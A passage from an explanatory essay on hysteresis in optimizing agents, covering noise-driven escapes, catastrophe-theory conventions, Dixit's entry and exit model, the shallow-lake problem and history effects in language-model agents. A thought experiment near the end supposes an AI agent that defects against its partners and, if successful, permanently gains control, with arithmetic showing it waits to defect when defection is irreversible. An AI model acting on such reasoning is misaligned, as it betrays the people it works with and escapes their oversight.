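where B is the drop in payoff from the peak to the bottom of the dip, and a and b are the curvatures of the payoff at these two points. At θ = 0, the curvatures are 2 and 1 and the drop is 0.25, so τ is about 4.44·exp(0.25/T). At T = 0.05 this is roughly 660 units of time. At T = 0.02 it is 1.2 million. Reducing the noise by a factor of 2.5 makes the cyclist stay about 1,800 times longer.

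The formula assumes weak noise and a peak and dip with nonzero curvature. At a fold, a curvature vanishes, and Berglund and Gentz (2008) point out in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* that the formula breaks down in that case.

Suppose θ rises from −0.4 to 0.4 over 10,000 time units, then falls back over another 10,000. At T = 0.05, the cyclist has plenty of time to switch while the two sides are nearly equal. At T = 0.02, the cyclist almost never crosses near θ = 0. But as θ rises, the left peak sinks relative to the dip, and the escape time falls to about 13,000 units at θ = 0.1 and 350 at θ = 0.2. Adding up the chances of escape along the way gives the estimates below. The width is the distance between the θ at which half of many such cyclists have changed sides on the way up and the θ at which half have changed back on the way down.

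| Noise T | Duration of each leg | Approximate loop width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any slow sweep | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.05 |

In the 10,000-unit sweep, there is a clear loop only at T = 0.02. At T = 0.05 a small gap remains, and individual cyclists switch back and forth between the sides near zero. The loop at T = 0.02 also narrows as the sweep slows, but making the sweep a hundred times longer still leaves more than a third of the width. With any noise at all, a slow enough sweep would close the loop, so whether a noisy agent shows hysteresis depends on the sweep speed.

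Berglund and Gentz say the sweep must be slow compared with settling in one well but fast compared with escaping from it. The cyclist settles near a peak in about half a unit of time. At T = 0.02, the escape time is 1.2 million units, so a leg of 10,000 units is well within both limits. At T = 0.05, the escape time is only 660 units, so the same sweep is too slow to show much of a loop.

### The delay and Maxwell conventions

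Catastrophe theorists use two rules to predict behaviour from the same payoff function when it has several peaks. Under the delay convention, the system stays at its local optimum until that optimum vanishes at a fold, then jumps, which produces hysteresis. Under the Maxwell convention, the system is always at the global optimum, so it jumps when two peaks tie for highest and shows no hysteresis.

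In 1979 the physicist Robert Gilmore related the two conventions to the time scales of a single noisy process. The noisy climber follows the delay convention if the escape time is much longer than the sweep, and the Maxwell convention if the escape time is much shorter and the noise is weak. The cyclist at T = 0.02 lies between these limits, with a loop about half as wide as the delay convention predicts. In *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*, Diener and Poston (1981) asked more generally how a system moves if it normally settles into a minimum exponentially fast but the minima keep shifting.

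Water can follow either convention. Ordinary boiling and condensation fit the Maxwell convention, which Zeeman explains by averaging over many particles. Superheated water fits the delay convention, and physicists have used this to detect subatomic particles in bubble chambers.

Noise usually shrinks a loop because it makes the jumps happen earlier. According to *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, sufficiently strong noise reduces the loop's area by an amount of order σ^(4/3), where σ corresponds to √(2T) for the cyclist. Moving θ faster enlarges the loop. But noise can also produce a loop in a sweep that would otherwise be too short to show one. Without noise, a cyclist who starts on the left stays there as θ goes from −0.3 to 0.3 and back, since θ never reaches a fold. At T = 0.02, the cyclist usually crosses when θ has risen to about 0.2 and returns when it has fallen to about −0.2.

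Ecologists face the same difficulty when they look for alternative stable states in nature, such as seaweed beds and mussel beds on the same rocky shore. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015), in *Cusps and butterflies*, list nine signs of such states and warn that two of them, hysteresis and divergence, may not occur in noisy systems. They add that slow recovery from disturbances, which some ecologists use as an early warning of a jump, also occurs in systems that change smoothly. For example, when μ = 0, the cyclist's recovery becomes very slow near θ = 0, but the cyclist never jumps because the payoff has only one peak.

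### The criticism of applied catastrophe theory

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the use of catastrophe theory in biology and the social sciences. They objected that many of the models put numbers on things nobody knew how to measure, and assumed without evidence that the behaviour minimized or maximized some smooth function. Thom's theorem classifies sudden changes only for processes that minimize or maximize such a function.

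Zeeman's dog example shows why the objection was strong. Zeeman proposed measuring rage by how far the dog opens its mouth and fear by how far it flattens its ears. But a cusp-shaped graph of behaviour against rage and fear does not explain why a dog would stay on one sheet of the graph until it reaches the edge. Zeeman had conceded this in 1976. He called such models phenomenological and suggested, only as a hypothesis, that stable brain states hold a mood in place.

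Defenders replied that a cusp model is a hypothesis that experiments can support or refute. Zeeman named five features that belong together: two modes of behaviour, jumps between them, hysteresis, an intermediate range that the system never occupies, and divergence. Anyone who finds one should look for the other four. This makes the models testable, but less sharply than it seems, because a defender can explain jumps without hysteresis by saying that the system follows the Maxwell convention. To rule this out, an experimenter needs independent evidence about the noise and the speed of settling.

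The criticism matters most where the only evidence for the payoff is the jumps it is supposed to explain. It matters less where the payoff and the search rule are specified, as they were for the cyclist, because we can then calculate the folds. Petraitis and Dudgeon note that ecologists overlooked catastrophe theory and later reinvented it.

### Agents with a limited search

Most agents fall between purely local and fully global. Suppose the cyclist stays at the current peak unless some line within distance h is better. At θ = 0.2, the nearest line on the far side that beats the left peak is 1.08 away. A cyclist with h = 1.08 therefore switches at 0.2 on the way up and at −0.2 on the way down, for a loop 0.4 wide. The loop is 0.6 wide with h = 0.70 and 0.2 wide with h = 1.43. It disappears with h = 2, because the cyclist can then see from one peak to the other. A wider search narrows the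 loop even if the agent always starts from its last choice.

People often start from their last choice when they plan movements. *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?* describes the standard example, a column of drawers. People who open the drawers from the top down keep their hand turned further palm-down than people who open the same drawers from the bottom up. According to the plan-modification hypothesis, they adapt the previous plan because this takes less mental effort than making a new one.

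In *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature*, Warburton, Brookes and colleagues (2024) gave 152 people a task much like the cyclist's. Each participant moved a stylus across a tablet to a target, passing an obstacle on the left or the right. In one block of trials the obstacle moved from left to right through 29 positions, in another it moved from right to left, and in a third the positions came in random order. When the obstacle moved steadily, participants kept passing it on the same side even after the route on the other side had become shorter.

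The researchers measured the bias at the central position, where the two routes are equally long. Breaking ties by habit, which adds no distance, could explain a bias there, but not why people also stuck with a route when it was the longer one. Two follow-up experiments with 20 people each found a weaker bias. One made participants wait an extra 1.5 seconds before moving, and the other removed the need to remember which of three targets to aim for. Having more time or attention for a choice apparently reduced the influence of the previous choice.

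Warburton and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from saving effort. In their model, after every attempt people update their estimate of how likely each route is to succeed, so a run of successes on the left makes the left look more promising. A simulation of this process produced the same pattern of results. Both explanations involve a state, but a person who reuses plans carries over a starting point for the search, whereas a person who learns from success carries over a belief about the payoff. More search at the moment of choice would directly help the person who reuses plans, but the person who learns from success would still be searching with a biased estimate.

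History can also make people switch early instead of late. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, Schütz (2026) had people walk through openings whose width changed in an ordered sequence. They walked straight through wide openings and turned their bodies for narrow ones. The "inverse hysteresis" in the title refers to early switching, which neither reusing the last plan nor climbing from the last position would explain.

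Simulated annealing deals with local optima by starting the search at a high T, where noise easily carries the agent across dips, and then lowering T step by step. Near θ = 0, a cyclist with 10,000 units of time left can't count on another crossing once T falls below about 0.03, because the escape time then exceeds the time remaining. An agent that fully reheats for each new θ forgets which side it was on, so the two legs of a sweep agree on average, though it may still freeze on the worse side by chance. An agent that anneals only once and then follows θ at low T is an ordinary local climber, and its hysteresis loop returns.

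### Decision-makers without time to settle

Even an agent that would eventually find the right choice may have to act before it has finished searching. Hysteresis then depends on the answer it gives when time runs out. *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun, 2017) describes two search methods that illustrate this.

In rejection sampling, the agent draws options at random from a default distribution and accepts each with a probability that rises with its payoff. If it has accepted nothing by the deadline, it draws one more option from the default distribution and takes it. If the default stays fixed, the agent is like the cyclist who always restarts from −1. Its choices may be poor, but they don't depend on earlier values of θ. They start to depend on those values if the agent uses yesterday's behaviour as today's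 default.

An agent using the Metropolis method starts from its current option and considers an alternative. It always accepts a better one, and accepts a worse one with probability exp(−loss/T). Like the noisy cyclist, it carries its position forward. Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated such an agent on a payoff with a single peak, which they moved from 0 to 1. When they moved the peak all at once, the agent took a few dozen trials to catch up, and its path differed clearly from the one it took when the peak moved the other way. When they moved the peak in 23 steps, the two paths were more alike.

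### Wasted payoff as a measure of hysteresis

Physicists can measure how irreversible a process is by the work it dissipates, and Daniel Braun's research group has applied this measure to decision-makers. Each time θ changes, the payoff of the agent's current choice changes before the agent can respond. The sum of these changes over a sweep is the total payoff the agent received from outside. The wasted payoff is how far this total falls short of the total for an agent that fully settles at every θ. Over a complete cycle, the settled agent's total is zero and the noiseless climber's total is minus the area of its loop, so the climber wastes a payoff equal to that area, which is 1.5 per cycle.

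*Jarzyski's equality and Crooks' fluctuation theorem for general Markov chains* (Hack, Gottwald and Braun, 2022) connects this quantity to the probabilities of whole sequences of choices. A sequence that wastes an amount w is exp(w/T) times as probable as the same sequence in reverse order when θ also runs backwards. The proof requires that the agent start out settled, and that at any constant θ, each sequence of its settled choices be as probable as its reverse. Under these conditions, Hack, Gottwald and Braun call the wasted amount an "unambiguous measure of hysteresis".

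For the cyclist at T = 0.02, the loop is 0.38 wide and has an area of about 0.75, so the ratio is roughly 10¹⁶. In the reversed sequence, the cyclist crosses too early, from the better side to the worse. A noisy climber of this kind almost never shows inverse hysteresis.

But the measure doesn't separate hysteresis from delay. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2013) analyses an agent that adapts perfectly but always one step late. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between two actions with equal probability, then the payoff of one falls by 2 and that of the other rises by 5. With T = 1, the formula gives a waste of 2.81 if the change happens all at once and 0.50 if it happens in four equal steps. This agent only lags, so its waste approaches zero as the number of steps grows, whereas the noiseless climber wastes 1.5 per cycle however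 slowly θ moves.

Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues tested the theory on people in *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (2023). Ten participants steered a cursor to a target without seeing their hand, while the computer rotated the cursor's direction by an angle that varied from trial to trial. Each participant completed 20 cycles of 66 trials, and in each cycle a series of 25 angles appeared first in one order and later in reverse. The average response to the same angle differed between the two orders, so the responses formed a visible loop when plotted against the angle.

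The theory predicts that the average of exp(−w/T) over repeated runs should equal 1. The confidence interval included 1 for eight of the ten participants. Some intervals were extremely wide, with one running from 0.26 to 48,758, so agreement was not always a demanding test. Still, when the researchers shuffled each participant's responses, only two or three participants on average remained consistent with the prediction.

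The hysteresis in this experiment is, strictly speaking, a delay. The assumed payoff has a single peak, at the hand direction that cancels the rotation, so a participant with enough time to adapt would not stay at a wrong angle. Hack and colleagues note that hysteresis would disappear after long enough adaptation. A task with two separate good responses, like the one with the obstacle, could show lasting hysteresis if researchers ran it at several speeds and the gap between the two directions stopped shrinking.

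## When sunk costs and irreversible acts give a perfect optimizer hysteresis

A cyclist who optimizes locally shows hysteresis because they never consider the far side of the road. A cyclist who compares every line on every lap can also show it if crossing the road takes time or effort.

### A kerb down the middle of the road

Suppose workers build a kerb down the middle of the road. The payoff of a lap is still U(x, θ), minus a penalty of c = 0.2 for riding over the kerb if the cyclist has changed sides since the previous lap. When θ is 0.05, the best line on the left has a payoff of 0.201 and the best line on the right has a payoff of 0.301. A cyclist already on the right stays there. A cyclist on the left also stays, because crossing would leave only 0.101. The two peaks differ by about 2θ, so the cyclist crosses to the right near θ = +0.1 as θ rises and back to the left near θ = −0.1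 as θ falls.

Each of these choices globally maximizes a payoff that depends on where the cyclist already is. The resulting loop is 0.2 wide, the same as for the cyclist in the previous section who could see 1.43 to either side. We can't tell the two cyclists apart from a sweep alone, but we can by removing the kerb, because the perfect optimizer's loop then closes and the short-sighted cyclist's does not.

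The kerb also changes what a loop's area means. On the open road, a nonzero area meant that the agent had missed the best choice somewhere. Here the area is 0.4, which equals the total penalty for the cyclist's two crossings in each cycle.

So far this cyclist has looked only one lap ahead, which exaggerates the loop. Crossing the kerb reduces the payoff by 0.2 once, while the better side gives a higher payoff on every later lap. Suppose the cyclist values each lap at 99% of the one before and knows that θ will rise slowly and stay positive for a long time. Delaying the crossing by one lap makes the 0.2 loss count for 1% less, a gain of 0.002, but gives up 2θ. The cyclist should therefore cross as soon as θ passes 0.001, and the loop almost disappears. The loop widens again when the cyclist doesn't know how θ will change.

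### Dixit's firm

The standard analysis of this problem is an economics paper, Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), which models a firm that can be idle or active. An active firm makes one unit a year at an operating cost of 1 and sells it at the market price P, which corresponds to θ. The price follows a random walk with no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. In Dixit's central case, an idle firm must pay 4 to enter and can't recover the money, leaving is free, and the interest rate is 2.5%.

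If the price never changed, the firm should enter at any price above 1.10, which is the operating cost of 1 plus 0.10 a year in interest on the entry cost of 4. Once inside, it should stay as long as the price covers the operating cost, because leaving would not recover the entry cost. This already gives a small hysteresis loop between prices of 1.00 and 1.10.

With a random price, the firm has to put a value on each of its two conditions. An idle firm earns nothing, but it has the right to enter later, and this right is worth more when the price is higher. An active firm has a stream of profits worth 40(P − 1) on average if it never leaves, plus the right to leave, which is worth more when the price is lower. Dixit treats the two conditions as options on each other. In the central case their values are

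idle: A·P^2.79

active: 40(P − 1) + B·P^(−1.79),

where the volatility and the interest rate determine the exponents.

Four conditions then fix A, B and the two trigger prices. At the entry price, being active must be worth 4 more than being idle. At the exit price, the two must be worth the same. At each trigger, the two value curves must also have the same slope, since otherwise the firm could gain by moving the trigger slightly. Solving these conditions, the firm enters at 1.4667, 33% above full cost, and leaves at 0.7657, 23% below operating cost.

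| Entry cost | Price volatility | Enters at | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the price starts at 1.00, climbs to 1.50 and falls back to 1.00, an idle firm becomes an active one and remains active.

An idle firm facing a price of 1.20 does better to wait, even though entering would bring profits worth 8 on average for an outlay of 4. With the right to leave included, entering at once is worth 9.54 after the outlay, while waiting is worth 10.59. A year's delay costs the firm 0.20 in profit but saves 0.10 in interest, and the firm still has its 4 if the price falls in the meantime. Similar reasoning keeps an active firm in the market at a price of 0.90, where it loses 0.10 a year. Staying is worth 5.28 and leaving 4.74, because a firm that leaves must pay 4 again to re-enter if the market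 recovers.

Real firms appear to act this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that they wait to invest until the price is well above long-run average cost, and accept operating losses for long periods before they quit. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, derives the same behavior for a broad class of price processes and for firms whose forecasts are consistent with the model, so the result does not depend on naive expectations. The paper also finds that the band tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

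Even slight irreversibility has a large effect. Cutting the entry cost tenfold, from 4 to 0.4, narrows the band only from 0.70 to about 0.30. Dixit's firm still enters when the price is 15% above full cost and leaves when it is 13% below operating cost. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) developed explicit formulas to explain this effect.

The cyclist's kerb gives a simple case. Let D(θ) be the value of being on the right minus the value of being on the left, and let θ wander at random with a standard deviation of s per lap. Treating laps as continuous, D satisfies

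rD = 2θ + (s²/2)D″

while the cyclist stays put, where r is the discount rate per lap. At the crossing threshold h, D equals the cost c and its slope is zero. When c is small, this gives h ≈ (3cs²/4)^(1/3). With c = 0.2 and both r and s equal to 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025, or 25 times the threshold when the cyclist knew that θ would stay positive. Because of the cube root, cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the band.

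When reading a sweep test, we should therefore consider what the planner expects θ to do as well as the cost of switching, because both affect the width of its loop. Random movements in θ widen a planner's loop by giving it a reason to wait, whereas the random nudges to a climber's position in the previous section usually shrink the climber's loop.

### When an AI agent should keep its plan

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to software agents whose plans break partway through, for example when an airline cancels a flight the agent has booked. The agent can carry on, repair the damaged part, make a new plan or give up. Changing the plan takes computation. It also inconveniences the people and other agents who relied on the old plan, which Tewari represents with a "stability price" for each changed action.

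Tewari proves that if every revision of a plan carries a penalty of at least some fixed amount, and giving up is not already the best option, the agent should ignore small mismatches between its plan and the world. It then keeps following a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh, which Tewari calls commitment hysteresis. If neither planning nor changing plans carries a penalty, the best policy is to replan at every disturbance, provided a new plan is worth having.

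With Tewari's baseline parameters and no stability penalty, an agent should replan rather than repair once the damage reaches about 32% of the plan's actions, counting every action that depends on a broken one. With a penalty of 0.25 per changed action, it should keep repairing until the damage reaches about 65%. Language models are making new plans easier to produce, so Tewari expects agents to drop their plans more readily unless their designers penalize them for it. These results are for optimal agents in a model, and Tewari did not measure whether existing agents behave this way.

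### Lakes with two best futures

A perfect planner can show hysteresis even without a fee for changing course. The standard example is a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Grüne, Kato and Semmler (2002), in *Solving Ecological Management Problems Using Dynamic Programming*, studied a planner who chooses the phosphorus input a at every moment. The amount x in the lake follows

dx/dt = a − 0.55x + x²/(1 + x²).

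The middle term is natural loss, and the last is phosphorus that returns from within the lake once the water is polluted. The planner's payoff at each moment is 2√a − kx²/2, where the first term is the benefit to farming from the input and the second is the harm to everyone else from dirty water. The planner discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. The control parameter is k, the weight on water quality.

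For some values of k, the best long-run plan depends on how dirty the lake is at the start. A Skiba point is a starting state from which two plans are equally good. The planner should steer towards a clean lake if the lake starts below this point, and towards a dirty one if it starts above.

| Weight on water quality, k | Dirty end state | Skiba point | Clean end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.548 | none | none |
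| 0.5 | 1.861 | 0.714 | 0.396 |
| 0.7 | 1.444 | 1.154 | 0.376 |
| 0.75 | none | none | 0.366 |

We can read these figures as a sweep test if we assume that k moves slowly and the planner treats each new value as permanent. At k = 0.3 the lake is dirty. As k rises to 0.5 and then 0.7, phosphorus falls to 1.861 and then 1.444 but stays above the Skiba point, so the planner keeps the lake dirty. By k = 0.75 only the clean state is optimal, and the planner cleans the lake. When k falls back to 0.5, phosphorus is at 0.396, below the Skiba point, so the planner keeps the lake clean. At k = 0.5, the same planner with the same preferences therefore maintains nearly five times as much phosphorus when k is rising as when it is falling.

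In this model, the lake would clear from any phosphorus level if the input stopped, because the natural loss always exceeds the phosphorus returning from within the lake. The planner leaves it dirty because cleaning it means giving up farm income now for better water later. A planner who starts with a clean lake gets the better water without first giving up that income.

At a Skiba point, as at a tie in the static problem, the best attainable value is continuous but has a corner, and the best input jumps. But at a Skiba point the jump happens as the starting state varies, with k held fixed. A jump in the plan need not make a lasting difference. In a version of the lake model with a second variable for phosphorus in the sediment, *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) reports a "weak Skiba point", where two equally good plans take different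 routes to the same end state. Two lakes that start on opposite sides of this point differ for a while and then converge.

Random disturbances weaken the dependence on history, as they did for the noisy climber. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) shows that noise moves an optimally managed lake back and forth between the clean and dirty conditions, and that the long-run distribution of phosphorus does not depend on where the lake began. The waiting times follow a law in the same family as Kramers' formula. But a planner adapts to the noise, so the barrier between the two conditions changes with the noise level. *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem* (2024) generalizes the law to include this effect.

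### The theorem with state included

The cyclist at the kerb, the firm and the lake planner all optimize perfectly, but none of them is memoryless. To cover such agents, let s be the state, such as the side of the road, whether the firm is active, or the phosphorus in the lake. At each step the agent picks the action a that maximizes

u(a, θ, s) + γE[V(θ′, s′)],

where u is the immediate payoff, θ′ and s′ are the next values of θ and s, V is the value of acting optimally from then on, and E averages over what might happen. If the probabilities of θ′ and s′ depend only on a, θ and s, then nothing else about the past enters this expression. Apart from ties, the best action is therefore a function of θ and s together, and history can matter only through s.

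Restoring θ therefore restores the behaviour if s returns as well. Hysteresis at a given θ requires s to differ between the two legs of the sweep in a way that changes the best action. The one-lap planner at the kerb shows hysteresis at θ = 0.05 but not at θ = 0.2, where it is on the right on both legs.

The theorem is empty if we choose the state after seeing the behaviour, because any behaviour is a function of θ and state when the state can include the whole past. If we name the state in advance, the theorem makes a testable prediction that two agents with the same θ and the same state will act alike, whatever their histories. A cyclist driven across the kerb in a van should then ride exactly like one who crossed it by their own effort. If the two ride differently, either we have left something out of the state or the agent is not optimizing the payoff we assumed.

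The agent's beliefs can also be part of the state. If θ tends to keep moving in its current direction, a good planner will forecast θ from its recent movements, and may act differently at the same θ depending on whether θ is rising or falling. This requires no cost or physical change beyond something that makes the forecast relevant, such as a kerb.

### A thought experiment about defection

In a hypothetical case, an agent works with partners and each day either cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives a reward of 0.5, while defecting gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The control parameter θ is the chance that defection succeeds. It rises from 0.3 to 0.8, perhaps because the partners become inattentive, and then falls back to 0.3.

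Suppose first that the agent can switch freely and that one day's choice has no effect on the next. It defects when θ is above 0.5 and cooperates when it is below 0.5, whether θ is rising or falling. Once the partners start paying attention again, the agent goes back to cooperating.

If each switch costs 0.1, for instance because the agent has to rearrange its work, an agent that looks one day ahead starts defecting at θ = 0.6 and returns to cooperation only at θ = 0.4. At θ = 0.5 it may cooperate or defect, depending on what it was doing before. Its partners can still restore cooperation, but they have to lower θ to 0.4, not just back below the 0.6 at which defection began. If returning cost 0.6 instead of 0.1, the agent would go back only at θ = −0.1, which is impossible because θ is a probability.

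In the final case, the first defection changes the world permanently. If it succeeds, the agent gains control of what it wanted and receives 1 every day from then on. If it fails, the partners exclude the agent and it receives 0 from then on. When θ later falls to 0.3, nothing changes, because θ was the chance that the defection would succeed, and the defection is already over. Debates about irreversible AI failure concern this kind of case.

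The agent reasons equally well throughout, but its behaviour is fully reversible only when switching is free and has no lasting effects. An observer who knew only that the agent was a perfect optimizer could not predict whether restoring θ would bring back its earlier behaviour.

Making defection permanent also affects what the agent does before it defects. Suppose θ is 0.55 today and will settle tomorrow at either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the agent values each day at 90% of the one before. Permanent success is then worth 10, and cooperating forever is worth 5. Defecting today is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Cooperating today and deciding tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (½ × 8 + ½ × 5) = 6.35, so the agent waits. If it could switch freely, it would defect today, because 0.55 is more than the 0.5 it gets from a day of cooperation. An agent may therefore cooperate for longer when defection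 is irreversible, but this doesn't show that it could be brought back to cooperation after defecting.

Investors face the same choice. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it can be optimal with reasonable parameters to wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its cost. With the interest rate and volatility of Dixit's central case, and a cost that stays constant over time, the benefits would need to be about 1.56 times the cost.

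### Rational persistence and the sunk-cost fallacy

Dixit's firm stays in business because of the future cost of re-entry, not because of what it has already paid. It therefore does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep going with a failing project because of past spending, even when that spending has no bearing on what happens next. A firm that received its plant as a gift would also stay until the price fell to 0.7657, if returning would cost it the same 4. A firm that had paid 4 but could return for free would leave as soon as the price fell below 1.

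This distinction suggests a test in which one holds θ and everything that affects future payoffs fixed, varies only past spending, and sees whether behaviour changes. Persistence at a loss does not by itself establish the fallacy. Bragger (1998) found experimentally that an uncertain environment can affect whether people keep investing while costs exceed profits, as Dixit's theory would suggest.

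Experiments of this kind on language models have given mixed results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B descriptions of failing projects, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The sentence never changed the rate of continuing by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. But the descriptions stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the test easy, and Bose tried only one model.

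Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide $20 million between two company divisions. The model gave a division that had done badly $4.65 million on average if the model had originally chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People tend to put more into their own failed choices. But when two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another condition, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. This last result is weak evidence of the sunk cost fallacy, because the prompt also tied the executive's stock options and reputation to the division, so the model may have been responding to incentives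 that still applied.

A task that scores persistence against what the situation requires avoids this problem. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used one in which participants fill nets and can switch between goals. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched about as readily as people. GPT-5 switched less readily and filled fewer nets on average as a result, although it chose equally well once it switched. Another model, Centaur, switched too readily.

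*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a past failure can hinder a model. Models had to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents, in which one trail led to the answer and another led nowhere. Before a model began, the researchers inserted a record of ten earlier steps, which either followed the dead end or covered neutral documents at similar length. The question, the documents and the remaining budget of 12 tool calls were the same in both conditions. If anything, ten fruitless steps should have encouraged the model to change direction.

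Eight of nine models were nevertheless less likely to reach the productive trail after the dead end than after the neutral record. The rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, and from 87% to 23.5% for Qwen3-Next. Telling the models that the earlier work was someone else's made no detectable difference, which is evidence against attributing the drop to responsibility for one's own decisions. Obedience may explain part of the effect, because the inserted record ended with an instruction to continue the investigation from where it had left off.

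## Conversation history and stored memory in language-model agents

Xiao and Yu's models received the dead end as text and had not taken those ten steps themselves. Reading the text did not change their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed while people use a language model. Unless someone trains the model further, its past can affect it only through its context, the text it receives when it produces its next output.

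### The same text gives the same probabilities

A language model takes a context and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits, which take the place of payoffs, into probabilities. The software around the model draws a token with these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes this as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state, which here is the whole context.

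Two calls with the same weights, settings and context have the same distribution of outputs, whatever the model processed between them. If θ includes everything in the context, the model is a memoryless agent. It is not a global optimizer, because it never compares all possible answers, and the best answer need not be the most probable. It resembles a local optimizer that starts every search from the same point.

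Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the application stores the dialogue and sends it again with each request. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) explains this using a game of Twenty Questions. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Yes" when the player asked if a man-made object was relatively small, and the game led to the guess "Lamp". When the player repeated the question after the same history, the model could give a different answer. It had not settled on an object in advance. But once an answer produced partly by chance is in the transcript, the agent's later answers depend on it.

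Conversation history doesn't always make an agent repeat itself. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave decision problems in Korean to 26 models from four companies. When they fixed the state from which a model had to decide, its decisions hardly varied. With their own earlier answers as context, the newer models reversed their decisions at an average rate of 0.385. The rate fell to 0.069 when the models had to separate facts, assumptions and values before deciding.

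### How stored text becomes state

Within a conversation, the agent's state is the transcript. Between conversations, an agent can keep notes in a file or database, and the surrounding software can copy them into later contexts. Some agents can also edit the self-description that opens each context. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) distinguishes the agent, whose external memory may hold a record of past inputs and outputs, from the model, which retains nothing.

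OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi all offer memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of how developers and coding agents manage memory together, found that among the major agents it examined, only Kimi's provider published a specific capacity limit, which is 50 entries.

A stored note has no effect until it enters a context. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had four relevant notes in its memory store, working tools for reading them and instructions that encouraged it to do so, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. In another run, software inserted the notes automatically, and the agent then looked up a note, deleted a warning that its own work had made obsolete and saved a new note. An agent with a memory feature may therefore behave exactly like one without it, and unread notes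 do not count as state in the sense used here.

### Leftover text and self-sustaining habits

Past text can affect an agent's current behaviour in two ways. An old instruction may stay in the context and affect every answer until someone deletes it. Or the agent's behaviour may produce new text that makes the same behaviour more likely, so the behaviour can continue even after the original text is gone. In the second case, the agent has two stable behaviours under the same outside conditions, like the cyclist's two peaks.

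A simple model shows when such habits form. Suppose an agent can answer tersely or thoroughly and sees only its current instructions and its last n answers. Let m be the share of those answers that were terse, θ the push towards terseness from the instructions, and k the strength with which the agent imitates itself. The probability that the next answer is terse is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ − k(2m − 1))).

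When n is large, m settles where P equals m. A small change in m changes P by at most k/2 times as much. If k is below 2, the influence of old answers dies away and m has only one resting value at each θ, so slow sweeps show no hysteresis. If k is above 2, m has two resting values for some range of θ. With k = 3 and θ = 0, for example, the agent is terse either 93% or 7% of the time. As θ changes slowly, the agent switches habits only at about θ = ±0.415, even though the answers from the start of the sweep left the window long ago. The agent will eventually switch by chance even between these values, but the wait grows roughly exponentially with n.

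Repetition loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same word or passage, are the clearest measured example of a self-reinforcing habit. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces them to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Reasoning models attend mostly to the start of the context and to the most recent tokens. Once repeated text fills the recent part of the context, the model attends to it more, which makes another repetition more likely.

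Farid measured how two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, escape such loops. At low temperature, the chance of escape is roughly proportional to exp(−g/T), where g is the gap between the logit of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. The noisy cyclist's escape follows the same exponential law. With only two candidate tokens and g = 5, the chance of escape at that step is about one in 150 at T = 1 and one in 22,000 at T = 0.5. Unlike the depth of the cyclist's dip, which is fixed, the gap widens as the repetitions accumulate and then levels off.

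According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), the model has some chance of leaving the loop at every step if the software samples from all tokens. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. If the repeated token alone has more than 95% at every step, the model can't leave the loop. The software can subtract a penalty from that token's logit, but if the token's probability is 99.9%, the penalty must exceed about 3.96 before the software can sample any other token.

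At a fixed temperature, the same model can continue varied text or repeat itself for a long time, depending on what it has already written. Farid tried raising the temperature whenever GPT-2 started to loop. This removed exact loops, but the text was no more coherent than at the best fixed temperature, which Farid attributes to the repetitions still in the context.

### Pressure and retraction within a conversation

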